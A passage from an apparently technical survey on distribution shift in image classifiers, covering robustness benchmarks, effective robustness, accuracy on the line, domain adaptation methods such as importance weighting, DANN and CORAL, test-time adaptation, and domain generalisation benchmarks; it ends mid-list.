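Researchers usually collect a second set of unmodified images with reliable labels and compare a classifier's accuracy on it with its accuracy on the original test set. Many of these second sets use ImageNet's classes, so researchers can evaluate existing ImageNet classifiers on them without further training.

| Test set | What differs from the training data |
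|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Very little: new photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure |
| ObjectNet | Unusual camera angles, object positions and scenes, for 113 of ImageNet's classes |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs from Flickr and other websites that a ResNet-50 misclassified, in 200 classes |
| ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch | The style: paintings, sculptures and sketches |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | The hospital: tissue slides from three hospitals in training and from a fourth in testing |
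| iWildCam-WILDS | The camera: animals photographed by camera traps that supplied no training images |
| FMoW-WILDS | The year and region: satellite images from 2002–2013 in training and 2016–2018 in testing, scored by accuracy in the worst region |
| Amazon-WILDS | The user: product reviews by people who wrote none of the training reviews |

The last four come from WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits WILDS with showing that even methods that excel on synthetic shifts have large gaps on natural ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) attributes the difference between the hospitals mostly to staining and imaging protocols. A classifier may learn staining artefacts because they help at the first three hospitals, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) warns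 that relying on them can lower accuracy at the fourth.

ImageNet-A scores need more careful interpretation than the others because the dataset's makers chose images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. The images were therefore extremely hard for networks similar to ResNet-50, but much less so for its successors.

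### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

Taori and colleagues argue that accuracy on shifted data reflects both a classifier's robustness and how good it is in general. In their example, one classifier falls from 80% on ordinary test images to 75% on shifted ones, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, even though it loses 14 points and the first loses only five. The size of the drop isn't a good measure either, since a classifier that guesses at random loses nothing.

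They therefore compare each classifier with ordinary ones of the same clean accuracy. Write acc₁ for accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ for accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) for the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with clean accuracy x typically reach. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

To estimate β, they fitted a straight line to the accuracies of 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special measures for robustness. They first put both accuracies on a logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. If β(80%) were 68% and β(90%) were 82%, the first classifier in the example would have an effective robustness of +7 points and the second one of −6 points.

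A training method can raise ρ and still do harm, by lowering clean accuracy so far that very little is expected of the model. Relative robustness guards against this. It compares a model f′ trained with the method to the same model f without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A useful method needs both ρ and τ to be positive. On a test that counts the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average ρ of +6.7 points, so on average they were more accurate than ordinary networks with equally low clean accuracy. But the ResNet-50s among them had an average τ of −8.5 points, so on average they were less accurate on the test than without adversarial training.

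Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, including seven natural shifts. The models included ordinary ones, 86 with some robustness intervention, and 30 trained on much more data. For the ordinary models, clean accuracy closely predicted shifted accuracy, with an r² of 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. Newer architectures improved on the shifted images by about as much as their clean accuracy predicted.

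Only larger and more diverse training data helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't help much on the dataset shifts. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had the highest effective robustness, at 2.1 points. One trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points. EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million images, gained 1.1, reducing the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. But another network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23. Shrinking the ImageNet training set by a factor of up to 32 didn't change effective robustness, so the number of images doesn't seem to explain the gains. On ImageNet-R, models with extra data gained much more, up to 29.1 points.

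### Sketches in the training data

Those results are for the models available in 2020. CLIP and its successors have since far outperformed ImageNet-trained networks on some of these tests, but not all. The table gives accuracies for CLIP models of one size, taken from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023).

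| Training data | ImageNet | V2 | ObjectNet | A | R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million images | 63.4% | 56.0% | 44.1% | 31.4% | 69.2% | 42.3% |
| LAION, 400 million | 62.9% | 55.1% | 43.9% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 49.4% |
| LAION without duplicates, plus ImageNet | 68.7% | 59.7% | 44.0% | 23.3% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
| The same, minus images close to the tests | 68.1% | 58.6% | 44.4% | 22.2% | 67.9% | 44.1% |

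ImageNet-trained networks with 68% clean accuracy would get only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's advantage there is about 30 points or more, far more than the one or two points on 2020's dataset shifts. However, the CLIP models still lose seven to ten points on ImageNetV2.

One possible explanation is that data from the web already contains the test images or similar ones. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch have near duplicates in LAION, while only 0.04% have near duplicates in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of sketches when LAION contained a near copy and 35% when it contained nothing similar.

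To find out how much this matters, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the closest training images and retrained the model:

1. Find the ImageNet training image most similar to each test image, measuring similarity between embeddings from another CLIP model.
2. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that.
3. Train a new CLIP model on what remains.

Deleting the training images that most resembled ImageNet-Sketch, 8.3 million of 201 million, lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test set from 50.2% to 44.8%. This was still 30 percentage points above the accuracy expected of an ImageNet-trained network. The researchers concluded that close resemblance between training and test images isn't the main reason for CLIP's performance.

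The procedure deletes sketches of dogs that look like a test sketch of a dog, but it leaves many other sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier pruning were renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics. To try to remove the whole style, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, setting the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted as photographs were photographs. They then trained a CLIP model from scratch on the resulting 57 million photographs. They compared it with models trained on other sets of the same size, testing all the models on versions of the test sets that contained only the intended style.

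| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Training without renditions cut the model's accuracy on renditions by more than half but didn't reduce its accuracy on photographs, so a general loss of quality can't explain the gap. The photographs-only model reached around 0.4 times the comparison model's accuracy on most rendition tests, whether the training sets had 4 million images or 57 million, so more photographs alone are unlikely to close the gap. The filter that removed renditions was strict and also removed ambiguous images, such as collages and stylised photographs, and their absence may account for part of the difference.

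Together the experiments suggest that CLIP needs to have trained on sketches to recognize a test sketch, but not on a near copy of it. It can apparently combine what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from sketches of other things to recognize a sketched dog. Success on ImageNet-Sketch therefore isn't evidence that CLIP can handle a style absent from its training data. Li and colleagues built LAION-C, a corruption benchmark, because web training data also contains common corruptions.

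On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the photographs-only model kept the effective robustness of models trained on the whole of LAION. CLIP's advantage on unusual photographs therefore comes from something other than the non-photographic images in its training data. It could come from unusual photographs in that data, but photographs like those in ImageNet-A are hard to remove because they have no common style for a filter to detect.

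### Accuracy on the line

Taori and colleagues' straight line covered only ImageNet models. Miller and colleagues tested how general it is, with more than 3,000 models and several training sets. They used the probit scale, Φ⁻¹, which is very similar to the logit scale. On many shifts the models followed

Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + b

where acc_P is clean accuracy, acc_Q is shifted accuracy, and a and b are constants for that pair of datasets. They called this accuracy on the line. R² was 0.996 for ImageNetV2, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 with fog and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks on CIFAR-10. Training for longer or on more images from P moved a model along the line, not off it.

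A simple model shows how such regularity could arise. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud with centre yμ and standard deviation σ in each of n dimensions. A linear classifier whose weights θ have length 1 is then right with probability acc_P = Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now let the shift multiply the class centres by s, move them by an amount t in a random direction Δ, and multiply the noise by c. Putting the new centre sμ + tΔ and the new noise cσ into the same formula gives

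Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = (s/c) · Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + (t/cσ) · θ·Δ

The last term differs between classifiers, but it is tiny in high dimensions because a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one. With 150,528 pixel values, θ·Δ is typically about 0.003. Dropping this term leaves a line with slope s/c. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 80% clean accuracy gets about 72% on the shifted data, and one with 95% gets about 87%.

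The argument holds only if θ is unrelated to Δ. If an attacker chooses Δ after looking at θ, the linear trend no longer holds. Pretraining data that contain information about the shift can raise a model above the line, which is consistent with CLIP's results on sketches. The argument also assumes round clouds, and the covariance of the noise affects the fit in practice. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise of equal variance to every pixel of CIFAR-10, R² was 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

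Two of the WILDS datasets fit the line less well. For animal photographs from new cameras, R² was 0.88 among pretrained models and 0.54 among models trained from scratch. For tissue slides, there was no linear trend. Networks that were about 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals ranged from 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, to 95% on slides from the new hospital.

### Better at home, worse away

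Clean accuracy can also be negatively correlated with accuracy on shifted data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked at the tissue slides again. They took ten encoders trained identically except for the random seed, froze them, and trained many linear heads on each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every encoder, heads with higher clean accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital.

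The encoder was frozen, so all the heads in each comparison used the same representation. It contained information that would have worked better at the new hospital, but longer training on the old hospitals' slides made the head rely on that information less.

The ordinary heads covered only a narrow range of clean accuracy, so Teney and colleagues trained further sets of heads with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. The trade-off became obvious across the wider range, where clean and shifted accuracy improved together before shifted accuracy began to fall. Nobody would normally train many of the heads that showed the trade-off most clearly, so the practical harm from ignoring it may be modest on this dataset. But ordinary training methods also produced inverse correlations, to varying extents, on four of five further datasets.

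Earlier researchers could easily have missed this trade-off between clean and shifted accuracy. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten encoders and kept only heads trained for ten passes, the downward slopes disappeared. The points formed a vertical streak instead, because the models had similar accuracy on clean data but very different accuracy on shifted data. Choosing models by clean accuracy, as most benchmarks recommend, also hides the trade-off, because it discards the models that do best on shifted data before anyone tests them.

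### What a straight line can hide

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that when better models do better on every test set, the test sets may not contain the shifts that would expose spurious features. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that spurious features rarely cause trouble in practice.

Suppose one classifier uses an object's shape and is right 85% of the time on any test set. Another uses only the background and is right whenever the background is typical of the class, as it is in 95% of the training images. On a test set where 90% of backgrounds are typical, the background classifier is still more accurate, by 90% to 85%, so the model that does better on clean data also does better on shifted data. The order reverses only on a test set with far fewer typical backgrounds, say 30%, where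 the low accuracy of the background classifier shows that it can't recognise the objects.

*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a 2025 account of this work by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives a medical example. In one collection of X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube does well on similar X-rays but misses the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

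Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under these conditions. Most of the leading test sets they examined still showed the line. But the absence of the line doesn't prove that the conditions hold. The line also disappears under the Gaussian noise that Miller and colleagues tested, apparently because of the shape of the noise rather than a misleading background. A test set without the line is therefore a candidate for testing reliance on spurious features, but researchers still have to check what changed. Test sets with the line remain useful for studying the shifts they contain, such as satellite images from a new year.

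Averages can hide the problem within a single test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched widely used test sets for groups of images on which models with higher clean accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the shifted test set. A search like this could find such a group by chance, but the researchers report that the images within a group have something in common, which would make chance a less likely explanation.

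### Scenes made to order

Researchers can use image generators to test models on objects with unusual backgrounds or companions without needing photographs of them. Sivakumar and colleagues use a language model to change each caption in one of three ways: adding another object or creature, altering the look of the labelled object, or changing the setting. Their program discards captions to which a second language model assigns too low a probability. This removes garbled sentences, but a fluent sentence can still describe a very unlikely scene, such as a dragonfly on a teacup among tiny planets.

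The drop of about 45% in classification accuracy was measured across five image collections. On ImageNet, the average accuracy of four classifiers was 77.0% after one edit, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. For vision-language models, the program edited photographs from two question-answering collections and kept the questions unchanged. The test included only questions whose answer is a physical object, so that the object detector could check that the object was still in the picture. Accuracy fell by about 23% overall and by as much as 41%.

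The artificial look of generated images doesn't explain the drops in accuracy, since accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point on images generated from a plain caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly".

The program keeps the pictures with the highest loss on a surrogate model, normally ResNet-50 for classification, which explains part of the poor performance. The four-classifier average above includes ResNet-50, which is bound to do badly on pictures chosen for its mistakes. But classifiers not used in the selection also did much worse, and this held for each of six surrogates with quite different architectures and training. The pictures therefore reveal weaknesses that many classifiers share, but they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

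Keeping the pictures that cause the highest loss can also keep mislabelled ones, because a wrong label also causes a high loss. Seven people checked 699 generated pictures, and in 79 of them the detector had marked the labelled object as present although the people couldn't see it. That is about 16% of the pictures the detector accepted. These pictures were made without the detector in the loop, so the share in the final test sets could differ, and selecting for high loss might well increase it.

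Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable answers. When all six surrogates agreed on the hardest edit, it was most often a hot-air balloon. Three classifiers not used in the selection were 11.9 points less accurate on those pictures than on other versions of the same scene. Balloons are an ImageNet class, so a classifier that answers "balloon" when a dog stands in front of one has named something in the picture, but the scoring accepts only "dog".

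The choice of models also limits the result. The classifiers had between 26 and 304 million parameters. The targets averaged 27.1% accuracy on the real photographs of ImageNet-A and 22.6% on generated pictures of the same classes after three edits, so the generated scenes were somewhat harder for these models than photographs that people had selected for difficulty. The question-answering models came from families such as Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. GPT-6 Luna wrote the edited captions, but Sivakumar and colleagues didn't test it on the pictures, and the drops may not apply to the strongest multimodal models of late 2026.

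## How can a model be adapted to a new domain without new labels?

A hospital that buys a new scanner soon has thousands of images from it, but few or no confirmed labels for them. Domain adaptation uses these unlabelled images (the target) and labelled images from the old scanner (the source) to make a classifier work on the target. Unlabelled images can't show whether the labels have changed, so each method depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same. The oldest method assumes covariate shift.

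### Giving some source examples more weight

Under covariate shift, P(y|x) is the same in both domains, so a classifier's average loss on inputs of kind x, written ℓ(x), is the same too. Only the frequency of each input changes:

target loss = Σₓ Q(x) ℓ(x) = Σₓ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · ℓ(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the source. A developer can therefore estimate the target loss from source examples alone, by multiplying the loss on each by its importance weight

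w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)

Hidetoshi Shimodaira set out this approach in 2000, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

In the X-ray example, covariate shift raised the share of images with high shadow from 50% to 80%. Each high-shadow image therefore gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each of the rest gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The classifier is right on 80% of high-shadow images and 90% of the rest, so the weighted accuracy is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 82%. This is the true target accuracy, and computing it requires no target labels.

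Uneven weights make the estimate noisier, because a few examples count for a lot. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

For 1,000 source images, half of them with high shadow, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (500 × 1.6² + 500 × 0.4²), or about 735. If only 1% of the source images had high shadow, the weights would be 80 and 0.2, and the effective sample size would be about 16.

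If the source had no high-shadow images, computing their weight would require dividing by zero, and no reweighting could supply the missing information. Importance weighting therefore works only if every input possible in the target is also possible in the source, which may well not be true for a new scanner.

The weights also have to be estimated. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* advises against estimating P(x) and Q(x) separately and dividing, since estimating a density is hard. An alternative, used in DetectShift, is to train a classifier to tell source images from target images. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives an image probability d of coming from the target, the weight is d/(1 − d). For high-shadow images, d is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615, which gives a weight of 1.6 again. But if the classifier can recognise the scanner from every image, d is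 close to zero on all the source images and the weights are useless.

Even correctly weighting the training examples may hardly affect a deep network. Storkey argued that weighting mainly helps models that are too simple to be accurate on all inputs. A large network can fit every training example, so reducing its error on some examples doesn't require increasing it on others.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to separate cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weighting had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data the share of images classified as dogs no longer clearly depended on it. Networks trained with different weightings agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random seed (78%).

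Earlier theory on linear networks suggests why the effect of importance weighting fades during training. When a classifier can separate the training data perfectly, long training moves its boundary towards the one farthest from the nearest examples of each class. That boundary depends on where the examples are, so giving some of them more weight doesn't move it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the fading.

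Penalising large network weights (L2 regularisation) restored part of the effect of importance weighting. However, *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the size of this recovery depends on settings unrelated to the importance weights. Leaving out examples of one class did change the predictions, so resampling may be better when data are plentiful.

These results are less discouraging for short training runs. In Byrd and Lipton's experiment with BERT, a language model, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. Byrd and Lipton weighted examples by class, as one would under label shift, so their experiments are only indirect evidence about covariate shift.

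### A bound on the target error

Importance weighting needs P(y|x) to stay exactly the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped this requirement and asked how bad a source-trained classifier could be on the target. Let H be the set of classifiers under consideration, for two classes, and let err_P and err_Q be error rates on the source and the target. Then for every h in H,

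err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The first term is the ordinary source error. The second measures how differently the two domains look to classifiers in H:

d(P, Q) = 2 · max over h₁, h₂ in H of | Pr_P[h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)] − Pr_Q[h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)] |

It is large if some pair of classifiers agrees on nearly all source inputs and disagrees on many target inputs. The last term is the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains:

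λ = min over h in H of [ err_P(h) + err_Q(h) ]

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves this minimum. On the target, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds that on the source by at most ½ d(P, Q). On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most err_P(h) + err_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

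A developer can measure err_P with source labels and estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but estimating λ requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough target labels to estimate λ wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier.

In the X-ray example under concept shift, the measurable terms of the bound fall well below the true target error because they leave out λ. The images are the same in both domains, so d is zero, and the source error is 15%. The measurable terms therefore add up to 15%, while the true target error is 35%. The best single rule for both domains is still to predict pneumonia for high shadow. Its errors are 15% on the source and 35% on the target, so λ, their sum, is 50%. The full bound is 65%, which is correct but loose.

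The bound is even looser with real samples, because estimating d from m′ unlabelled inputs per domain adds a term for sampling error. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on product reviews, using linear classifiers on 1,600 words and word pairs. With 6,000 unlabelled reviews per domain, the sampling-error term alone is about 9, although no error rate can exceed 1. They used the theory only for its qualitative predictions, which held up. Classifiers did worse on clothing reviews when the training reviews came from a domain that was easier to tell apart from clothing. They treated λ as negligible, reasoning that words of praise mean much the same for any product.

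### Making the representations alike

The bound suggests training an encoder so that source and target have similar representations, which makes d small, while a head on top keeps the source error small. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, did this with DANN, the method that brought no overall gain on Cai and colleagues' satellite images. It adds a second head, the domain classifier, which predicts whether a representation came from the source or the target. Each training step goes as follows:

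1. Take a batch that is half labelled source images and half unlabelled target images, and compute their representations.
2. Compute the label head's loss on the source half, L_label.
3. Compute the domain classifier's loss on the whole batch, L_domain.
4. Update the label head to lower L_label and the domain classifier to lower L_domain.
5. Update the encoder to lower L_label − γ L_domain.

The minus sign in the last step pushes the encoder towards representations from which the domain classifier can't identify the domain. Ganin and colleagues implemented it with a "gradient reversal layer", which leaves the representation unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. In their image experiments, they raised γ gradually from 0 to 1 to limit the domain classifier's influence on the encoder early in training, when the classifier had learned little.

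Covariance matching, or CORAL, does something similar without a second classifier. It computes the covariance matrix of the features in each half of the batch, C_P and C_Q, and adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = L_label + γ ‖C_P − C_Q‖²

where the norm is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. If a feature varies three times as much on the new scanner as on the old one, the penalty pushes the encoder to even out the spread. Matching covariances is a weaker demand than DANN's, since two collections of vectors can have the same spreads and correlations and still be easy to tell apart.

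When Ganin and colleagues trained on artificial images of numbers and tested on photographs of house numbers, DANN closed almost 80% of the gap between training on the source alone and training with target labels. It helped much less on product reviews, where its accuracy averaged 76.3% over 12 pairs of product types, compared with 76.1% for the same network without the domain classifier.

The ordinary network's accuracy on the reviews rose to 80.3% when it used a representation learned by an autoencoder. The autoencoder was trained on unlabelled reviews from both domains to reconstruct each review from a copy with about half of its entries deleted. Accuracy rose even though source and target were easier to tell apart in this representation than in the raw data. The bound allows this because a representation can also lower the source error or λ, so the distance between domains alone is a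 poor guide to accuracy. Adding DANN reduced the distance and raised accuracy to 81.3%.

### When alignment must fail

Perfect alignment does harm if the class proportions differ between domains. Suppose 50% of source patients and 80% of target patients have pneumonia, and the encoder produces the same distribution of representations for both domains. Any head then predicts pneumonia for the same share of patients in both.

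In the source, the head predicts pneumonia for a share r when the true share is 0.5, so its error rate is at least |r − 0.5|. In the target, its error rate is at least |0.8 − r|. Together,

err_P + err_Q ≥ |r − 0.5| + |0.8 − r| ≥ 0.3

The source and target error rates therefore sum to at least 30 percentage points for any classifier head. A classifier that is perfect on the source misclassifies at least 30% of the target, even if a different encoder would have allowed perfect accuracy on both. Reweighting the source classes to match the target's class proportions before aligning would remove this obstacle, but it requires knowing those proportions.

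Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound that also covers imperfect alignment. For these proportions and perfect alignment, it guarantees only that the sum is at least 3.7 points, so the simple argument gives a much stronger bound here.

Alignment can also fail when the class proportions are equal in both domains. In an example from the same paper, each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies every input correctly in both domains.

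Suppose the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of representations are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they align perfectly, and half of each domain is positive. But the source positives are above ½ and the target positives are below it. Any head that classifies a representation correctly for one domain therefore misclassifies it for the other, and the two error rates always sum to 100%. Alignment has reduced the part of the bound that developers can measure, but it has raised λ, which they can't measure, from 0 for the original inputs to 1 for the representations.

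Zhao and colleagues also ran DANN on three collections of digits with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The decline fits the theory, though the experiment didn't isolate class proportions as the cause. It is also a practical problem, because a developer without target labels can't tell when to stop training.

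In 2021, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added unlabelled data to WILDS, a benchmark of natural distribution shifts. Methods that used these data, including DANN and CORAL, had only limited success in improving on ordinary training.

### Adapting during use

DANN needs the source data while it adapts, and a hospital that has bought a finished classifier may not have them. Test-time adaptation needs only the trained model and the unlabelled inputs that arrive in use. Tent, which Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the standard example. It works on networks with batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts the mean of each feature, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. For each batch of test images, Tent does two things:

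1. It normalises with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch instead of those stored from training.
2. It adjusts the learned scales and offsets by a gradient step that lowers the entropy of the predictions, H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability given to class k.

Entropy is low when a prediction is confident. With two classes, it is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. The method relies on confident predictions being right more often, so lowering entropy tends to move representations away from the decision boundary on the correct side. On ImageNet-C, the first step alone reduced a ResNet-50's average error from 59.5% to 49.9%, and both steps together reduced it to 44.0%.

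Both steps can fail badly on small or unbalanced batches. Suppose a feature is 1 for patients with pneumonia and 0 for everyone else. In a balanced batch, normalisation turns these values into +1 and −1. In a batch from a ward where everyone has pneumonia, the mean is 1, so subtracting it leaves 0 for every patient and removes the evidence for the disease. A single-image batch causes the same problem for features that the network averages over the image. The second step can fail because a network can reach zero entropy, the minimum, by giving every image the same class with full confidence. Niu, Wu and colleagues observed this collapse in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), which tested single-image batches, mixed corruptions and unbalanced streams.

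Researchers have since developed many methods for CLIP. Most leave the image encoder unchanged and adjust the text prompts, embeddings or predictions. Adachi and colleagues found that such methods can fail on corrupted images, and argue that embeddings that have lost information can't be repaired afterwards. Their method updates the encoder instead. It also lowers entropy, but first rewards embeddings that are spread evenly over the sphere, because confidence is unreliable when corruption is severe.

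Bao and colleagues' Mint also updates the encoder, pushing the class averages apart to counter variance collapse, with CLIP's own predictions in place of labels. In a small batch this is harder than it sounds. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, most of the classes in a batch of 20 images appear only once, and that one image's embedding is then also the class average. Pushing the averages apart would merely push all the images apart. Mint therefore keeps running averages over everything it has processed:

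1. Predict a class for each image in the batch, and update the running average embedding of each predicted class and of all images.
2. Compute how the encoder's normalisation weights should change to move each image towards its class average and away from the overall average.
3. Average this direction with those from all earlier batches, and take one step.
4. Classify the batch with the adjusted encoder, comparing each image with a mixture of the class's text embedding and its average image embedding.
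5. Reset the encoder to its original weights, but keep the running averages.

The table gives accuracy at the highest severity, averaged over the 15 corruptions. The CLIP model is a different size for each dataset, so accuracies can't be compared across columns.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no adaptation | 59.0% | 35.8% | 39.6% | 21 seconds |
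| Ensemble baseline | 61.4% | 37.1% | 41.6% | not given |
| TPT (tunes the text prompt) | 62.8% | 36.0% | 41.1% | 23 minutes |
| WATT-S (best earlier method) | 67.1% | 41.9% | 43.9% | 50 minutes |
| Mint | 71.0% | 44.1% | 47.0% | 1 minute |

Mint's gains over unadapted CLIP range from 7.4 to 12.0 points. The earlier methods look weaker, since the simple ensemble baseline beat four of the eight that Bao and colleagues tested on ImageNet-C. Tent was not among them.

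With batches of a single image, Mint still reached 70.5%, 43.1% and 45.8%. It can therefore work on images that arrive one at a time, but these results don't show that it helps with the first few, since it accumulates information over thousands of images. The main tests were also fairly easy, because each stream contained one type of corruption and the benchmarks have equal numbers of images in every class. The results therefore don't show whether Mint would work when the classes are unbalanced, as in a ward where everyone has pneumonia. Its theoretical justification assumes that CLIP's initial predictions depend more on the class than on background or noise, which severe corruption could make false.

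### Training for domains nobody has seen

In domain generalisation, the developer has no target data, not even unlabelled inputs. The developer has labelled data from several domains, say four hospitals, and wants a classifier that works at a fifth. Many methods apply the ideas above to the training domains, for example by using CORAL or DANN to align features across the four hospitals, in the hope that features shared by all four will also work at the fifth.

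In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz asked how much these methods improve on ordinary training, which pools all the domains and minimises the average loss. They built DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets, each divided into domains. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each dataset, they trained on all the domains but one and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each domain. Every method used the same network, the same data augmentation and the same number of randomly chosen hyperparameter settings.

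Ordinary training averaged 66.6%, compared with 67.5% for CORAL, the best of 13 specialised methods, and 66.1% for DANN. Earlier papers had reported larger advantages for specialised methods, and much of the difference between those results and these seems to come from how carefully researchers tuned the ordinary baseline.

SWAD, which Cha, Chun and colleagues published in 2021, does improve on ordinary training. It averages the network's weights over many steps of an ordinary training run. On the five more realistic DomainBed datasets, it reached 66.9%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training and 64.6% for CORAL. SWAD doesn't use the division into domains, so its success is further evidence against the idea that matching the training domains is what matters.

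Pretraining makes newer comparisons harder to interpret. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), divided DomainBed's images by how well a pretrained model matched each one to the name of its class. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method they tested struggled on the rest. Rising scores may therefore come more from better pretrained encoders than from better ways of generalising from the training domains. This agrees with the experiments on CLIP and sketches, where accuracy on renditions depended heavily on whether the training data contained any.

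### Which target data may a test use?

Scores from these methods are comparable only if the methods had access to the same data. The table follows the distinctions in Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change*.

| Setting | What the developer starts with | Target data available for adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Labelled data from several source domains | None |
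| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled source data | A collection of unlabelled inputs |
| Test-time adaptation | A trained model | Unlabelled inputs as they arrive |

None of the three allows target labels, except to compute the final score. But researchers have to choose settings for every method, such as γ, the learning rate and the number of training steps. If they try many settings and keep the one with the highest target accuracy, they have used the target labels to make that choice.

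DomainBed measured how much this matters by also choosing settings on labelled data from the test domain. This raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 66.6% to 68.7%, a gain more than twice CORAL's advantage over ordinary training. On photographs from camera traps, accuracy rose from 46.1% to 53.0%. A paper that tuned its new method this way, but tuned its baseline without labels from the test domain, could therefore report a large improvement even if the method were no better.

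Choosing settings on source data avoids the problem but may favour models that do well only on the source. Ganin and colleagues used a cleverer procedure for the product reviews, called reverse validation:

1. Adapt a classifier from source to target as usual.
2. Use it to label the target inputs.
3. Adapt a second classifier in the opposite direction, treating these predicted labels as correct.
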